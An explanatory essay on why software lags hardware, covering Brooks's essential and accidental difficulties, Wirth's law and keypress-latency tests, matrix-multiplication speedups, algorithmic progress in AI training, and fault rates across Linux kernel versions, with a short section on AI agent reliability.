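# Why software quality lags hardware and what that predicts about AI reliability

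## What it means for software to lag hardware

Hardware is the physical machine, and software is the programs that run on it. Engineers usually judge hardware progress by price-performance, the amount of computing that a given sum of money buys. If $1,000 buys a machine that does one million additions a second, and ten years later buys one that does a hundred million, price-performance has risen a hundredfold. Hardware did improve at roughly that rate. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks put the gain at a factor of a million in 30 years, or a hundredfold every decade.

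Software has no yardstick as simple, and the common complaint that it lags hardware runs together at least four claims.

One claim is that programs run more slowly than their hardware allows. Critics often blame bloat, the growth in a program's size and use of resources beyond what its added functions need. A note-taking program that grew from 2 megabytes to 200 between versions and still only stores notes has bloated. If it also gained speech transcription, that feature accounts for part of the growth, and it takes real work to find out how much. Critics in the 1960s decried operating systems, the programs that manage a computer on behalf of all the others, for the memory and machine time they used, but by 1986 Brooks thought them an excellent way to use cheap hardware. Timings of everyday jobs on successive generations of machines test both the speed claim and Wirth's law, the adage that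 software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster.

A different complaint is that programs fail about as often as they ever did. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is one test of this claim because its code is public and researchers can count the faults in successive versions. Flight-control software is a much harsher test because a failure can kill everyone on board.

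Software can also lag hardware in cost, since a program takes about as much labour to write as before. Studies of programmers' output bear on this, but whether cost lags depends on whether one means the developer's cost or the buyer's. Brooks observed that the buyer of a $2 million machine in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. The buyer of a $50,000 office machine in the 1980s could not, and changed the payroll procedure to suit a ready-made package. The package was not necessarily cheaper to write, but its buyers shared the cost.

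The remaining claim is that firms spent heavily on computers without a matching rise in measured output per hour, a pattern economists call the productivity paradox. Researchers can test this claim with national statistics. It could be true even if every program were fast, sound and cheap, because a firm can use good software badly.

### Faults, failures and regressions

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a defect in the code. A fault is dormant while it has no effect, which can last for years, and becomes active when it puts the system into a wrong state. Even then, the user may never notice.

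Excel 2007 had a small, well-documented bug. A user who multiplied 77.1 by 850 saw 100,000 in the cell instead of 65,535. Plus Magazine reported that the program computed the right value but displayed it wrongly, and that the fault affected just twelve numbers, six at or just below 65,535 and six at or just below 65,536. Every unpatched copy of Excel 2007 had the fault, but a copy failed only when a calculation produced one of those twelve numbers.

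The failure rate is the number of failures per hour, mile, run or input. An accountant whose sheets produce one of those numbers twice in 1,000 hours of work has a failure rate of one per 500 hours. A teacher whose sums never come near 65,535 has a failure rate of zero with the same program. Because the failure rate depends on how the program is used, a count of faults is a poor substitute for it.

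The Excel fault was also a regression, meaning that something broke or slowed down in a newer version. Older versions displayed the same products correctly. Microsoft introduced the fault while changing Excel's calculation logic, Softpedia reported in *Well, 12 of them actually*.

### The "software crisis" of 1968

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty specialists from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany, for a conference on "software engineering", a phrase the organisers chose to be provocative. *Software Engineering*, the conference report edited by Naur and Randell (1969), records a debate over what some participants called the "software crisis" or "software gap". David and Fraser saw a widening gap between ambitions and achievements, and warned that a malfunction could be a matter of life and death. D'Agapeyeff complained of what programmers now call regressions.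 He said that big systems rest on layers of other people's programs, and suffer when a new version of a lower layer does not include everything in the old one.

Other participants disagreed. Buxton said that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well. Kolence disliked the word "crisis" and thought the trouble was in large systems, with no significant problems in sorting or payroll. The historian Thomas Haigh found in *Crisis, What Crisis?* (2010) that the phrase "software crisis" appears only in the editors' own text, not in the discussion they quote. He also found that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did the most to spread it in the 1970s.

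The conference is therefore weak evidence that software in general was failing. It is better evidence for Fraser's remark there that the industry was making great progress while the demands on it grew much faster. Such a lag can last indefinitely even as software improves, because people keep asking for more. Randell's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, reports that packaged software has been very successful, while some large one-off projects still have much the same problems as in 1968.

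### Brooks's argument

Brooks had led the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that drew considerable criticism at Garmisch. His 1986 essay is the classic explanation of the lag. Brooks claimed that no single development, in technology or in management, promised even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. But he thought a disciplined effort on many fronts should yield a tenfold gain.

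In "No Silver Bullet" (1986), Fred Brooks argued that software seems to improve slowly because hardware has improved unusually fast. Software would not look slow compared with cars or buildings. No other technology in history, he wrote, had gained a factor of a million in price-performance in 30 years, or let buyers choose whether to take the gain as speed or as savings. He attributed hardware's gains to a change in manufacture, from assembling computers out of parts to making them by an industrial process.

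The other half of the argument concerns software's own difficulties. Brooks, following Aristotle, divided them into essence and accident. The essence of a program is a set of interlocking concepts: the data, the relations among the data, and the algorithms. These stay the same whatever language the programmer uses. Accidental difficulties, such as having to write a calculation in terms of the machine's registers or wait hours for a test run, come from the tools available at the time. Brooks believed that the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the concepts, and that errors in writing them down were "fuzz" by comparison.

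"No Silver Bullet" attributes the essential difficulty of software to four properties, of which complexity bears most directly on reliability. No two parts of a program are alike, since a programmer who finds two similar parts merges them into one. A bigger program therefore has more distinct parts, most of which interact, so its complexity grows faster than its size. Nobody can list all the states it might enter, let alone understand them, and Brooks wrote that this makes software unreliable.

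Conformity means that a program has to fit rules and interfaces that other people devised, often for no deep reason. A payroll program must follow tax law however irregular it is, whereas a physicist can hope to find simple laws behind complicated phenomena. Changeability means that people must keep altering a successful program, because users stretch it to new purposes and it outlives the machine it first ran on. Invisibility means that no single picture shows all of a program's overlapping structures, which include the flow of control, the flow of data, and the dependencies among parts. By contrast, a floor plan lets an architect and a client spot contradictions, and a drawing captures a chip well because a chip is flat and layered.

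Brooks then reviewed the major advances in programming and found that each had removed an accidental difficulty. High-level languages let programmers write in terms of the problem instead of the machine, which raised productivity at least fivefold. Time-sharing gave programmers quick responses from a shared computer instead of making them wait a long time, so they no longer lost track of what they were doing. Such gains eventually run out; for example, people don't notice response times below about 100 milliseconds, so shortening them further brings no benefit.

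If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of the total effort, a tool that removes them all speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The work goes twice as fast when *a* is one half, and a tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine-tenths. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which would limit the combined gain from all future tools of this kind to less than a factor of two.

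For this reason Brooks rejected the proposed breakthroughs of the day one by one: new languages, graphical programming, faster workstations and artificial intelligence. AI in 1986 mostly meant expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules taken from human specialists. Brooks expected them only to pass on good practice to beginners, because the hard thing about software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He also doubted program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It took enormous labour at the time, and even a perfect proof doesn't show that the specification is right. He put his hopes in buying software instead of building it, making early prototypes that let clients discover what they want, growing programs piece by piece, and training great designers.

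### How much difficulty is accidental?

The arithmetic depends on the accidental share, which Brooks estimated from experience. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, thinks Brooks got it badly wrong. Luu mainly argues that nobody can put an upper limit on accidental difficulty without imagining the tasks that people never attempt because the tools make them hopeless. Microsoft's Windows 2000 project, for example, employed about 5,000 people but could merge only 100 changes into the shared code on a good day, because the tools for combining programmers' work were so poor. Later tools removed that obstacle. Luu also describes a routine job, fetching and classifying a large batch of log files, that would have taken at least ten times as long in 1986. He thinks the work that remains is still almost entirely accidental.

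These are one programmer's estimates, and sifting logs involves less design than building a new system. The gains also came from many tools over more than three decades, so they are consistent with Brooks's claim, which was about single inventions and single decades. But Luu does undermine Brooks's arithmetic. Brooks's formula assumes a fixed task, whereas better tools change which tasks people take on, and "less than a factor of two" looks far too low as a limit on the gains from everything that came after 1986.

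The dispute matters more in practice now that generative AI can produce code, tests and documentation at once, and so address many accidental difficulties together. If Luu's view of the accidental share is closer to the truth, a single such tool could deliver the tenfold gain that Brooks ruled out. Recent writing on software engineering tends to side with Brooks. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that AI moves the effort from writing code to specifying what to build, and that understanding and checking generated code may offset part of the saving. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) warns organisations against treating generated code as free capacity, since somebody must still own and maintain it. Both start from Brooks's distinction, so they extend his position to AI more than they test it. Measurements of software that AI writes and checks are better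 evidence.

### Capability and reliability

AI systems are also software, but their lag takes a form that Brooks did not discuss. Developers mostly report progress as capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time, usually measured by its average score on a set of tasks. Reliability is how dependably the system does what it is meant to do across repeated runs and ordinary changes in conditions.

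Two systems that answer a hundred kinds of customer request can both score 90 percent but fail in different ways. One handles ninety kinds correctly every time and always gets the same ten wrong, say those that involve group bookings. Its owner can send those ten kinds to human staff and leave the rest to the machine. The other system gets any request right nine times in ten, whatever the kind, so staff must either check everything or accept that one customer in ten gets a wrong answer. Taking the majority of three attempts raises its accuracy to about 97 percent if the errors are independent and each answer is simply right or wrong, but this doesn't help once the system has paid a refund to the wrong person.

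Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues base *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) on this distinction. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools over many steps. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be, in their words, "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". They split reliability into consistency from run to run, robustness to small changes such as a reworded request, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (limits on the harm a failure does). Across 15 models and two years of releases, they found only small gains in reliability, excluding safety, which they score separately.

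It is not yet clear whether failures in deployed AI systems will fall as fast as the systems' abilities rise. Capability gains do reduce failures, since a system whose success rate on its users' tasks rises from 90 to 99 percent fails a tenth as often. But Brooks expected software to be unreliable because nobody can enumerate the states of a complex program, and this reason applies even more to a language model, whose behaviour comes from training and which no designer specified part by part. Self-driving cars have the longest record of moving from impressive demonstrations to daily service. Running an agent on the same task several times measures its consistency directly, and comparing the length of task an AI completes at 50, 80 and 99 percent success shows how much ability is lost when higher reliability is required. Updates to deployed models can also cause regressions, as updates to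 Excel have, but in a model nobody can point to the faulty line.

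## Wirth's law and slower software on faster machines

Wirth's law is named after Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the programming language Pascal. Wirth published the adage in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) and credited it to Martin Reiser, who had written a manual for Wirth's operating system. Reiser had written more mildly in that manual that software "manages to outgrow hardware in size and sluggishness". Wirth offered the sharper version "with a touch of humor" and remarked that nobody can prove or refute laws this general.

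The article's evidence concerns program size. Around 1970 an interactive text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes, an operating system had to fit in the same space, and a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, had to fit in 32 kilobytes. By 1995 program editors used about 100 times as much memory, although in Wirth's view they still only inserted, deleted and moved text. From 1978 to 1993, Intel's 80x86 processors became 335 times as powerful and about three times as expensive, so a dollar bought roughly 110 times as much processing power.

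These figures do not establish the law as Wirth stated it. He gave no timings, and an editor 100 times larger need not run 100 times slower, since most of its code is not running at any given moment. He also wrote that the software of 1995 would have been unusable without hardware a thousand times faster, which implies that the hardware had kept up. His figures better support the weaker claim that much of the hardware gain went into something other than doing the old jobs faster.

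### Causes of bloat

Wirth distinguished the reasons people put up with bloat from the reasons programmers produce it. People put up with it because they expect the next machine to be fast enough, and because customers have trouble telling essential features from those that are merely nice to have. He counted overlapping windows and icons of antique mailboxes as nice to have.

Wirth thought time pressure was probably the main cause of bloat. A vendor who reaches the market first usually beats a rival who arrives later with a better design, so designers have little time to plan or to improve something that already works. Wirth believed good designs come from repeated revision, and that the most rewarding revisions make a program simpler. Programmers on a deadline instead patch a weakness by adding code.

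Vendors also adopt almost any feature that users want, whether or not it fits the original design, and every release has to offer more than the last. Because the design is monolithic, every customer pays for all the features, including the many they never use. Wirth preferred a small basic system that each customer could extend. He also suspected that vendors gain from complexity, because a customer who never masters a program keeps paying for support. He had no data for any of these causes, and his claim about vendors' motives is the most speculative.

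Hardware makers face deadlines and competition too, yet their products improved enormously. Wirth thought they mostly got better at copying designs and, to a lesser extent, at designing. A factory that learns to print transistors at half the width can fit four times as many on the same area of every chip it makes from then on. Copying a program already costs pennies, so a better way of copying it gains almost nothing. Wirth wrote that software "is all design", so it can improve only if people design better. Brooks similarly traced hardware's gains to a change in manufacture.

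The low cost of copying software also helps explain why bloat persists. The vendor pays for the design once, while every user pays for the extra memory and waits longer.

### Oberon

To show that bloat is avoidable, Wirth and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, a complete system for workstations, between 1986 and 1989. It had a file system, a window manager, networking, a compiler, and editors for text and graphics. They built it from scratch with about five person-years of work. Its core, including the editor and compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes, and the source code of the whole system fits in a single book.

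They kept it small partly by leaving out pictures and icons, so the basic system displayed only text. They also wrote it in a language they had designed, whose compiler rejects any operation that does not suit the type of data it acts on. Wirth thought this checking did more than anything else to speed the work, because it caught inconsistencies before the program ran and made the design safer to change.

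The core was also easy to extend. An email module, for example, could use the core's commands for editing text, so its programmer only had to add ways to receive, send, delete and list messages. The system loaded each module when a command first needed it and never kept two copies in memory.

Oberon shows that a small system can be useful, but not that a software company could have sold one. Wirth and Gutknecht decided what was essential and had no existing customers whose files and habits they needed to preserve, so they avoided much of the difficulty that Brooks called conformity and changeability. Wirth also concluded from the project that people should probably not build a system that no single person understands in significant detail. Few modern systems meet that standard, and no large language model does.

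### From keypress to screen

One direct way to test Wirth's law is to time the same job on old and new machines. In 2017 Luu timed one of the simplest jobs, showing a typed character on the screen. Luu filmed each computer at 240 frames a second, and the quickest ones again at 1,000. Each measurement ran from when the key started to move until the screen finished changing. Luu kept each system close to its default settings, since few users change them, and rounded the results to the nearest 10 milliseconds.

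In test results reprinted by The Mac Observer, an Apple IIe from 1983 took 30 milliseconds to show a typed character on screen. A PowerSpec desktop from 2017, running Windows 10 on a processor with about 4,000 times the clock speed, took 200 milliseconds, slightly longer than a data packet takes to travel around the world. The slowest computer in the test, however, was a Symbolics workstation from 1986, at 300 milliseconds.

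Much of the delay in the comparison between the Apple and the PowerSpec comes from outside the programs, so the comparison is weaker evidence for Wirth's law than it first appears. Luu, in *Keyboard latency*, found delays of 15 to 60 milliseconds between the start of a key's movement and the signal leaving the keyboard. The median keyboard took longer than the Apple IIe needed to register a keypress and display the character. Long key travel accounts for some of this delay, as do cheap circuits that check for a keypress only 100 to 200 times a second.

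The screen's refresh rate matters even more. In the 200-millisecond test, the PowerSpec's screen refreshed only 30 times a second, the most its built-in graphics could manage with that display. Under Linux, the same computer took 170 milliseconds at that rate and 90 milliseconds with a cheap video card that refreshed the screen 60 times a second.

The delay depends on how many frames the software holds back and how long the screen shows each one. On another machine, Luu inferred that the system was holding back about two and a half frames before showing a new one. That adds about 104 milliseconds at 24 frames a second, where each frame lasts 42 milliseconds, and about 15 milliseconds at 165 frames a second.

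The cleanest evidence about software comes from computers that Luu tested with two operating systems. An iMac G4 responded in 70 milliseconds under Mac OS 9 and 120 under its successor, OS X, so the newer software added 50 milliseconds on the same hardware. But OS X was also more reliable because it kept the memory of different programs apart, so a crash in one program no longer tended to bring down the whole machine. The timings don't show that this protection caused the delay.

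Very little of the delay is computation. Luu quotes Andy Matuschak, a former Apple engineer, who estimated that the actual work of responding to a touch on an iPhone takes a few milliseconds of processor time. Most of the rest is spent passing the event between processes and waiting for locks (which stop two processes from changing the same data at once) and the next screen refresh. On the Apple IIe, one simple piece of code wrote the character straight into display memory.

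To measure processing time alone, Michael Stapelberg (2018), in *kinX*, built a device that sent a keypress to a Linux computer and timed the reply. Linux took 0.15 milliseconds on average, and the text editor Emacs added 0.28. These times exclude drawing the character, where Luu found much of the delay. Both sets of measurements make sense if modern machines respond slowly mainly because they spend time waiting, which a faster processor does little to shorten.

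How much this matters depends on what people notice. Brooks put the threshold for noticing a delay at about 100 milliseconds. In what he called an unscientific experiment, Stapelberg had 17 people type on a keyboard that sometimes added a delay. All of them noticed an extra 100 milliseconds and some could not detect 75, but the most sensitive reliably noticed 15. The research lab Ink & Switch puts the threshold for a tap on a touchscreen at around 70 milliseconds, and knew of no study that had measured it for typing. On these figures, anyone would notice the difference between the Apple and the PowerSpec under Windows, but many people might miss the extra 60 milliseconds the PowerSpec took under Linux with the better screen.

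These tests cover no computer sold after 2018. In a 2022 update, Luu reported that some manufacturers had begun to sell keyboards and mice with much less delay. Something similar happened with terminals, the programs in which people type commands, and Luu concluded that "you get what you measure." Terminal developers had competed on how much text their programs could display per second because published benchmarks measured that. After Luu published figures for delay, some of them found buffering that they could remove.

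### One calculation, 53,000 times faster

In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the MIT professor Charles Leiserson (2018) uses matrix multiplication to show how much of a processor's speed ordinary programs waste. Typing needs too little computation to show this. He multiplies two matrices, each a table of numbers with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each entry in the answer is the sum of 4,096 products, so the job needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion additions and multiplications. Leiserson's machine has 18 processor cores and could in principle perform 836 billion of these operations a second.

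| Version | What changes | Seconds | Times faster than the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three nested loops in Python | 21,042 | – |
| 2 | The same loops in Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| 3 | The same loops in C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| 4 | Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 |
| 5 | Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | Work shared among 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 |
| 7 | Matrices handled in blocks | 1.79 | 1.7 |
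| 8 | Blocks divided into smaller blocks | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| 9 | Newer vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| 10 | Vector code written by hand, with other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8 |

The Python version takes almost six hours and uses less than a thousandth of one percent of the machine's peak speed. An interpreter reads each Python statement, works out what it means and carries it out, and it repeats this on each of the 69 billion passes through the innermost loop. Java starts out similarly but translates the most heavily used parts into machine code as the program runs. C's compiler translates everything before the program starts, and the C version runs 18 times as fast as the Python version.

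Reordering the loops changes the order in which the program reads memory but not the arithmetic. The machine stores a matrix row by row and fetches data from main memory in 64-byte lines of eight numbers. The original loops run down the columns of the second matrix, so each number they need is 4,096 places from the last, and they leave most of each line unused. The new loops run along the rows and use all eight numbers. For version 5, the programmer only has to set an option that tells the compiler to produce faster code.

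Using all the cores gives almost the ideal 18-fold speedup if the programmer divides the work at the right place. The job took about three seconds when Leiserson split the outermost loop among the cores, but 532 seconds when he split the innermost loop. The second version was about ten times slower than a single core because coordinating the cores took so much time.

Versions 7 and 8 make better use of the cache, the small, fast memory close to the processor. Computing one row of the answer, which has 4,096 entries, requires reading all 16.8 million numbers in the second matrix. Computing a 64-by-64 block, which also has 4,096 entries, takes only about 528,000 memory accesses. Version 8 repeatedly divides the matrices into quarters, so that some of the pieces are the right size for each level of cache. Leiserson's first attempt took 94 seconds because the program spent its time calling itself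 on tiny pieces. To avoid this, the program had to stop dividing at blocks of 32 by 32.

A vector instruction performs the same operation on several numbers at once. Compilers avoid the newest vector instructions by default because the program may have to run on older machines that lack them. Allowing them nearly doubled the speed. Writing the vector code by hand, together with other refinements, cut the time to 0.39 seconds, which is 53,292 times as fast as the Python version and about 42 percent of the machine's peak speed. Intel's professionally written library does the same job in 0.41 seconds, so a programmer who calls it gets almost all of the gain without doing the tuning.

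The slack used to be smaller. Leiserson lists Apple computers that sold for about $1,500, with clock speeds that rose from 1 megahertz in 1977 to 1.8 gigahertz in 2004. Over those years, old programs got faster without any work from programmers. Around 2004, chips reached the limit of the heat they could safely give off. Manufacturers then began to add cores and wider vector units, which help only programs adapted to use them. Hardware progress slowed sharply for programs that run on a single core. Wirth could not have listed this cause of disappointing speed in 1995.

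### Why most programs stay slow

Leiserson warns his students not to expect gains on this scale elsewhere. Matrix multiplication is easier to speed up than a payroll program or a web page because it repeats one simple step billions of times, and the steps barely depend on each other.

The usual reply to Wirth is that a programmer's time costs more than a machine's. Suppose a programmer who costs $100 an hour spends two weeks speeding up a report that runs for an hour each day on a machine that rents for $2 an hour. Even if the report then took no time at all, the company would save $730 a year and need about 11 years to recover the $8,000 it spent. But for a company with 10,000 busy machines, a 1 percent improvement frees 100 of them.

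In IEEE Spectrum in 2020, Leiserson and his colleagues Tao Schardl and Neil Thompson cited Google and Amazon as companies that tune their software for this reason. Tuning is riskier for most firms, because they may learn how much they gained only after paying for the work. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a paper in *Science* by the same three and others, predicts that gains from software will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

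Programmers also take shortcuts that each seem reasonable but together make software much slower. The IEEE Spectrum article gives the example of a system that only needs to recognise a spoken yes or no. Adapting a program that already recognises thousands of words is quicker than writing a small one. If each such shortcut is 80 percent as efficient as custom code, and a program combines twenty of them, its efficiency is 0.8²⁰, or a little over 1 percent, so it runs almost ninety times slower than it could.

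The argument about programmers' time counts only the vendor's costs. If ten million people each wait one extra second a day for a program, they lose about 2,800 hours a day, at no cost to the vendor. High salaries are therefore a better reason to accept slow code in a report that a company runs for itself than in a product with millions of users. AI may change this calculation by making programming cheaper, although it can also write bloated code.

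The other reply to Wirth is that people value what the extra code does. Wirth treated an editor as a tool for moving text around, but an 8,000-byte editor could hardly display Chinese. Stored as 16-by-16 dot patterns, the shapes alone of the 6,763 Chinese characters in China's 1980 national character set would fill about 216,000 bytes, more than the entire core of Oberon. Luu similarly notes that a modern keyboard's general-purpose processor often responds more slowly than the Apple IIe's dedicated chip, but lets users customise their keys.

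Leiserson describes performance as "the currency of computing", which programmers trade for other properties, such as correctness, ease of testing and reliability. For example, when a Python program tries to read past the end of a list, it stops with an error, while the same mistake in C can go unnoticed and corrupt other data. Checks of this kind account for some of the 18-fold difference in speed between the two languages, so a slower program may also be a more dependable one.

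Timings alone cannot show whether a slowdown brought some benefit or came only from what Wirth called "self-inflicted complexity". Tests of successive versions of the Linux kernel come closer to separating the two, because researchers can trace a slowdown to the change that caused it.

### Algorithms against hardware

The matrix example used the same basic method, or algorithm, throughout. A better algorithm can save far more time than better use of the machine. Suppose that one algorithm needs n² steps to process n items, and a newer one needs n × log₂ n. The newer one does about 100 times less work with 1,000 items and about 50,000 times less with a million. Faster hardware speeds up both by the same factor at any problem size, so the value of a better algorithm grows as people take on bigger problems.

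In 2021, Sherry and Thompson compared algorithmic progress with hardware progress by tracing the history of 113 computing problems. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reports their finding that algorithms for between 30 and 43 percent of the problems had improved at least as much as hardware did under Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Algorithms for about 14 percent had improved dramatically, while those for around half had barely improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) adds that the 30 to 43 percent figure applies to inputs of a million items. For smaller inputs, fewer algorithms would have kept pace.

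Studies of particular fields have found similar results. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) cites research showing that algorithms and hardware contributed gains of the same order in linear programming, a method for finding the best way to allocate limited resources. In SAT solving, which means determining whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware over twenty years.

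An earlier survey by Katja Grace covered SAT solving, chess, Go, physics simulations and a kind of optimisation problem. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Grace called these estimates optimistic because people pay more attention to fields that are advancing, and easily measured problems are likely to progress faster.

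That last reason may also explain why algorithms improved while everyday programs became bloated. People who write SAT solvers have a fixed problem and a public record to beat, and anyone can reuse a better method once a researcher publishes it. Few developers had a comparable score for how quickly a computer responds to a keypress until Luu measured the delay with a camera.

### Algorithms in AI training

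AI developers do have scores, and their gains from algorithms have been very large. Training a language model means adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous quantity of text, and the number of arithmetic operations this takes is called compute. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that capability *C* is related to training compute *F* by *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute.

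Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family share a training recipe but differ in size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. This estimate is very sensitive to *k*. It is about 4 times a year with *k* from the LLaMA 2 family alone and about 20 with *k* from LLaMA 3.1 alone. The full range is from no improvement to 50 times a year.

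Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Earlier work found a gain of about 3 times a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It includes the later stages of training and measures how much less computing developers need to match an existing level of capability.

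All these estimates are well above the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on a study of how quickly the price fell for running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Better hardware cut the price by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and better algorithms by a factor of about 3.2, though with wide uncertainty. Over five years, those rates compound to a factor of about 4 from hardware and about 350 from algorithms.

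Developers have also bought far more hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, close to the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

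Even so, algorithms and hardware are hard to separate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a breakdown of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training account for a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at any scale. As with the algorithm that needs n × log₂ n steps, most of the new methods gave large gains only because developers could afford very large runs. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

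## The Linux kernel's faults and slowdowns over successive versions

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It determines which program runs next, allocates memory, and reads and writes files. It also contains drivers, pieces of code that each operate one kind of device, such as a particular network card. Other programs use these services through system calls. A fault in the kernel can do more harm than one in a word processor because it can crash the whole computer or let an intruder take it over.

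The Linux kernel runs on phones, office servers and supercomputers. Its public code goes back to version 1.0, from 1994, so researchers can run the same test on many years of versions, which outsiders cannot do with Windows. The kernel has also grown enormously, which makes it useful for studying whether size and quality are linked.

### The same checks on every version

*An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) used static analysis, in which a program checks source code without running it, to find violations of twelve rules. One rule requires code to check whether a request for memory succeeded. When a request fails, the kernel returns a null pointer, which is not a usable address, and code that tries to use it can crash. Another rule forbids code to pause while it holds a spinlock, because any processor that needs the lock keeps waiting and the machine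 may freeze. Each checker also counted the places where its rule applied, which gives an error rate. For example, code that requests memory 100 times and skips the check three times has an error rate of 3 percent.

Chou and colleagues ran the checkers on 21 versions, from 1.0 to 2.4.1, and found 1,025 faults. For some kinds of fault, error rates in drivers were three to seven times as high as in the rest of the kernel. They suggested that driver authors often know their device better than they know the kernel, and that drivers get less testing because few sites have any given device.

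Palix, Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment ten years later in *Faults in Linux* (2011). Their longer account, *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), covers every version from 2.6.0 in December 2003 to 3.0 in July 2011. They had to rebuild the checkers from published descriptions, and the new ones found only 569 faults in version 2.4.1. The original study's totals and theirs therefore don't form a single series, although the trend within each study is informative. For the later versions, the checkers raised 5,169 distinct alarms, which the researchers reviewed by hand, judging 3,146 to be real faults.

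| | Versions 1.0 to 2.4.1 (1994–2001) | Versions 2.6.0 to 3.0 (2003–2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 16 times as many | 2.6 times as many |
| Faults of the kinds checked | more than 33 times as many | 12.5 percent more |
| Faults per line | about twice as many | 57 percent fewer |
| Average life of a fault | 1.8 years | 2.5 to 3 years |

### Faults per line and faults in total

Version 2.6.0 had 751 of these faults and version 3.0 had about 845, or fewer than 90 per million lines. Faults per line can fall while the total barely changes. Suppose a program has a million lines and 200 faults. If its developers add another million lines containing 150 faults and fix 150 faults over the same years, the program still has 200 faults, but the rate has dropped from 200 per million lines to 100.

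Palix and colleagues compared the number of new faults of certain kinds in each version of Linux with the number of times developers had modified a file. In the first ten versions, developers introduced about one such fault for every 180 modifications. The rate improved to one in 300 over the next ten versions, then worsened to about one in 250, so programmers did not become steadily more careful. By the end they were making 309 modifications a day, up from 138, so new faults arrived faster than before. The total number of faults stayed nearly level because people also removed them faster.

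Most machines run only a small part of the kernel, so neither the total number of faults nor the number per line directly measures what users experience. With the default settings for an ordinary PC, version 2.4.1 used about 175,000 of its 2.1 million lines, or 8 percent. New drivers for hardware the PC doesn't have raise the total without affecting that PC. Faults per line is the better guide to what the owner will notice if the PC runs the same parts of the kernel in each version, but the total matters more if each version also loads more code. The total matters most for security, because an attacker can choose the inputs and may need only one usable fault.

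Both studies also measure only part of software quality, because their checkers find local mistakes, such as a missing check, but cannot detect bad design. Chou and colleagues pointed out that their measure can make good code look worse than bad code. A module that needs only two memory requests and omits one check has an error rate of 50 percent, while a clumsy one that makes 100 requests and omits ten checks has a rate of 10 percent.

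Some of the improvement may also have come from publicity, and so may be limited to the faults and directories that researchers had singled out. By 2011 file systems and code for particular processor types had higher error rates than drivers, which had previously had the highest. Palix and colleagues suggested that the 2001 study had drawn attention to drivers.

### How long faults survive

Some faults were still present in the last kernel version that the researchers examined, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Counting them as fixed at that point would underestimate how long faults last. Both teams used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. It treats each remaining fault as having lasted at least until the last version examined.

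Chou and colleagues estimated that faults in the Linux kernel lasted 1.8 years on average. Allowing for fixes prompted by their own bug reports raised the estimate to 2.5 years, so the later figure of 2.5 to 3 years is less of a deterioration than it seems. Palix and colleagues found that half the faults were gone within just over a year and 80 percent within about three.

Faults likely to cause a visible problem had much shorter lifespans, as little as a year on average. How hard a fault was to find in the code made little difference to how long it lasted, so developers evidently put in the effort when something was plainly going wrong. The faults that remain for years are mostly ones that few users run into, and they are the hardest to deal with when a program must almost never fail.

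### Timing the kernel's core operations

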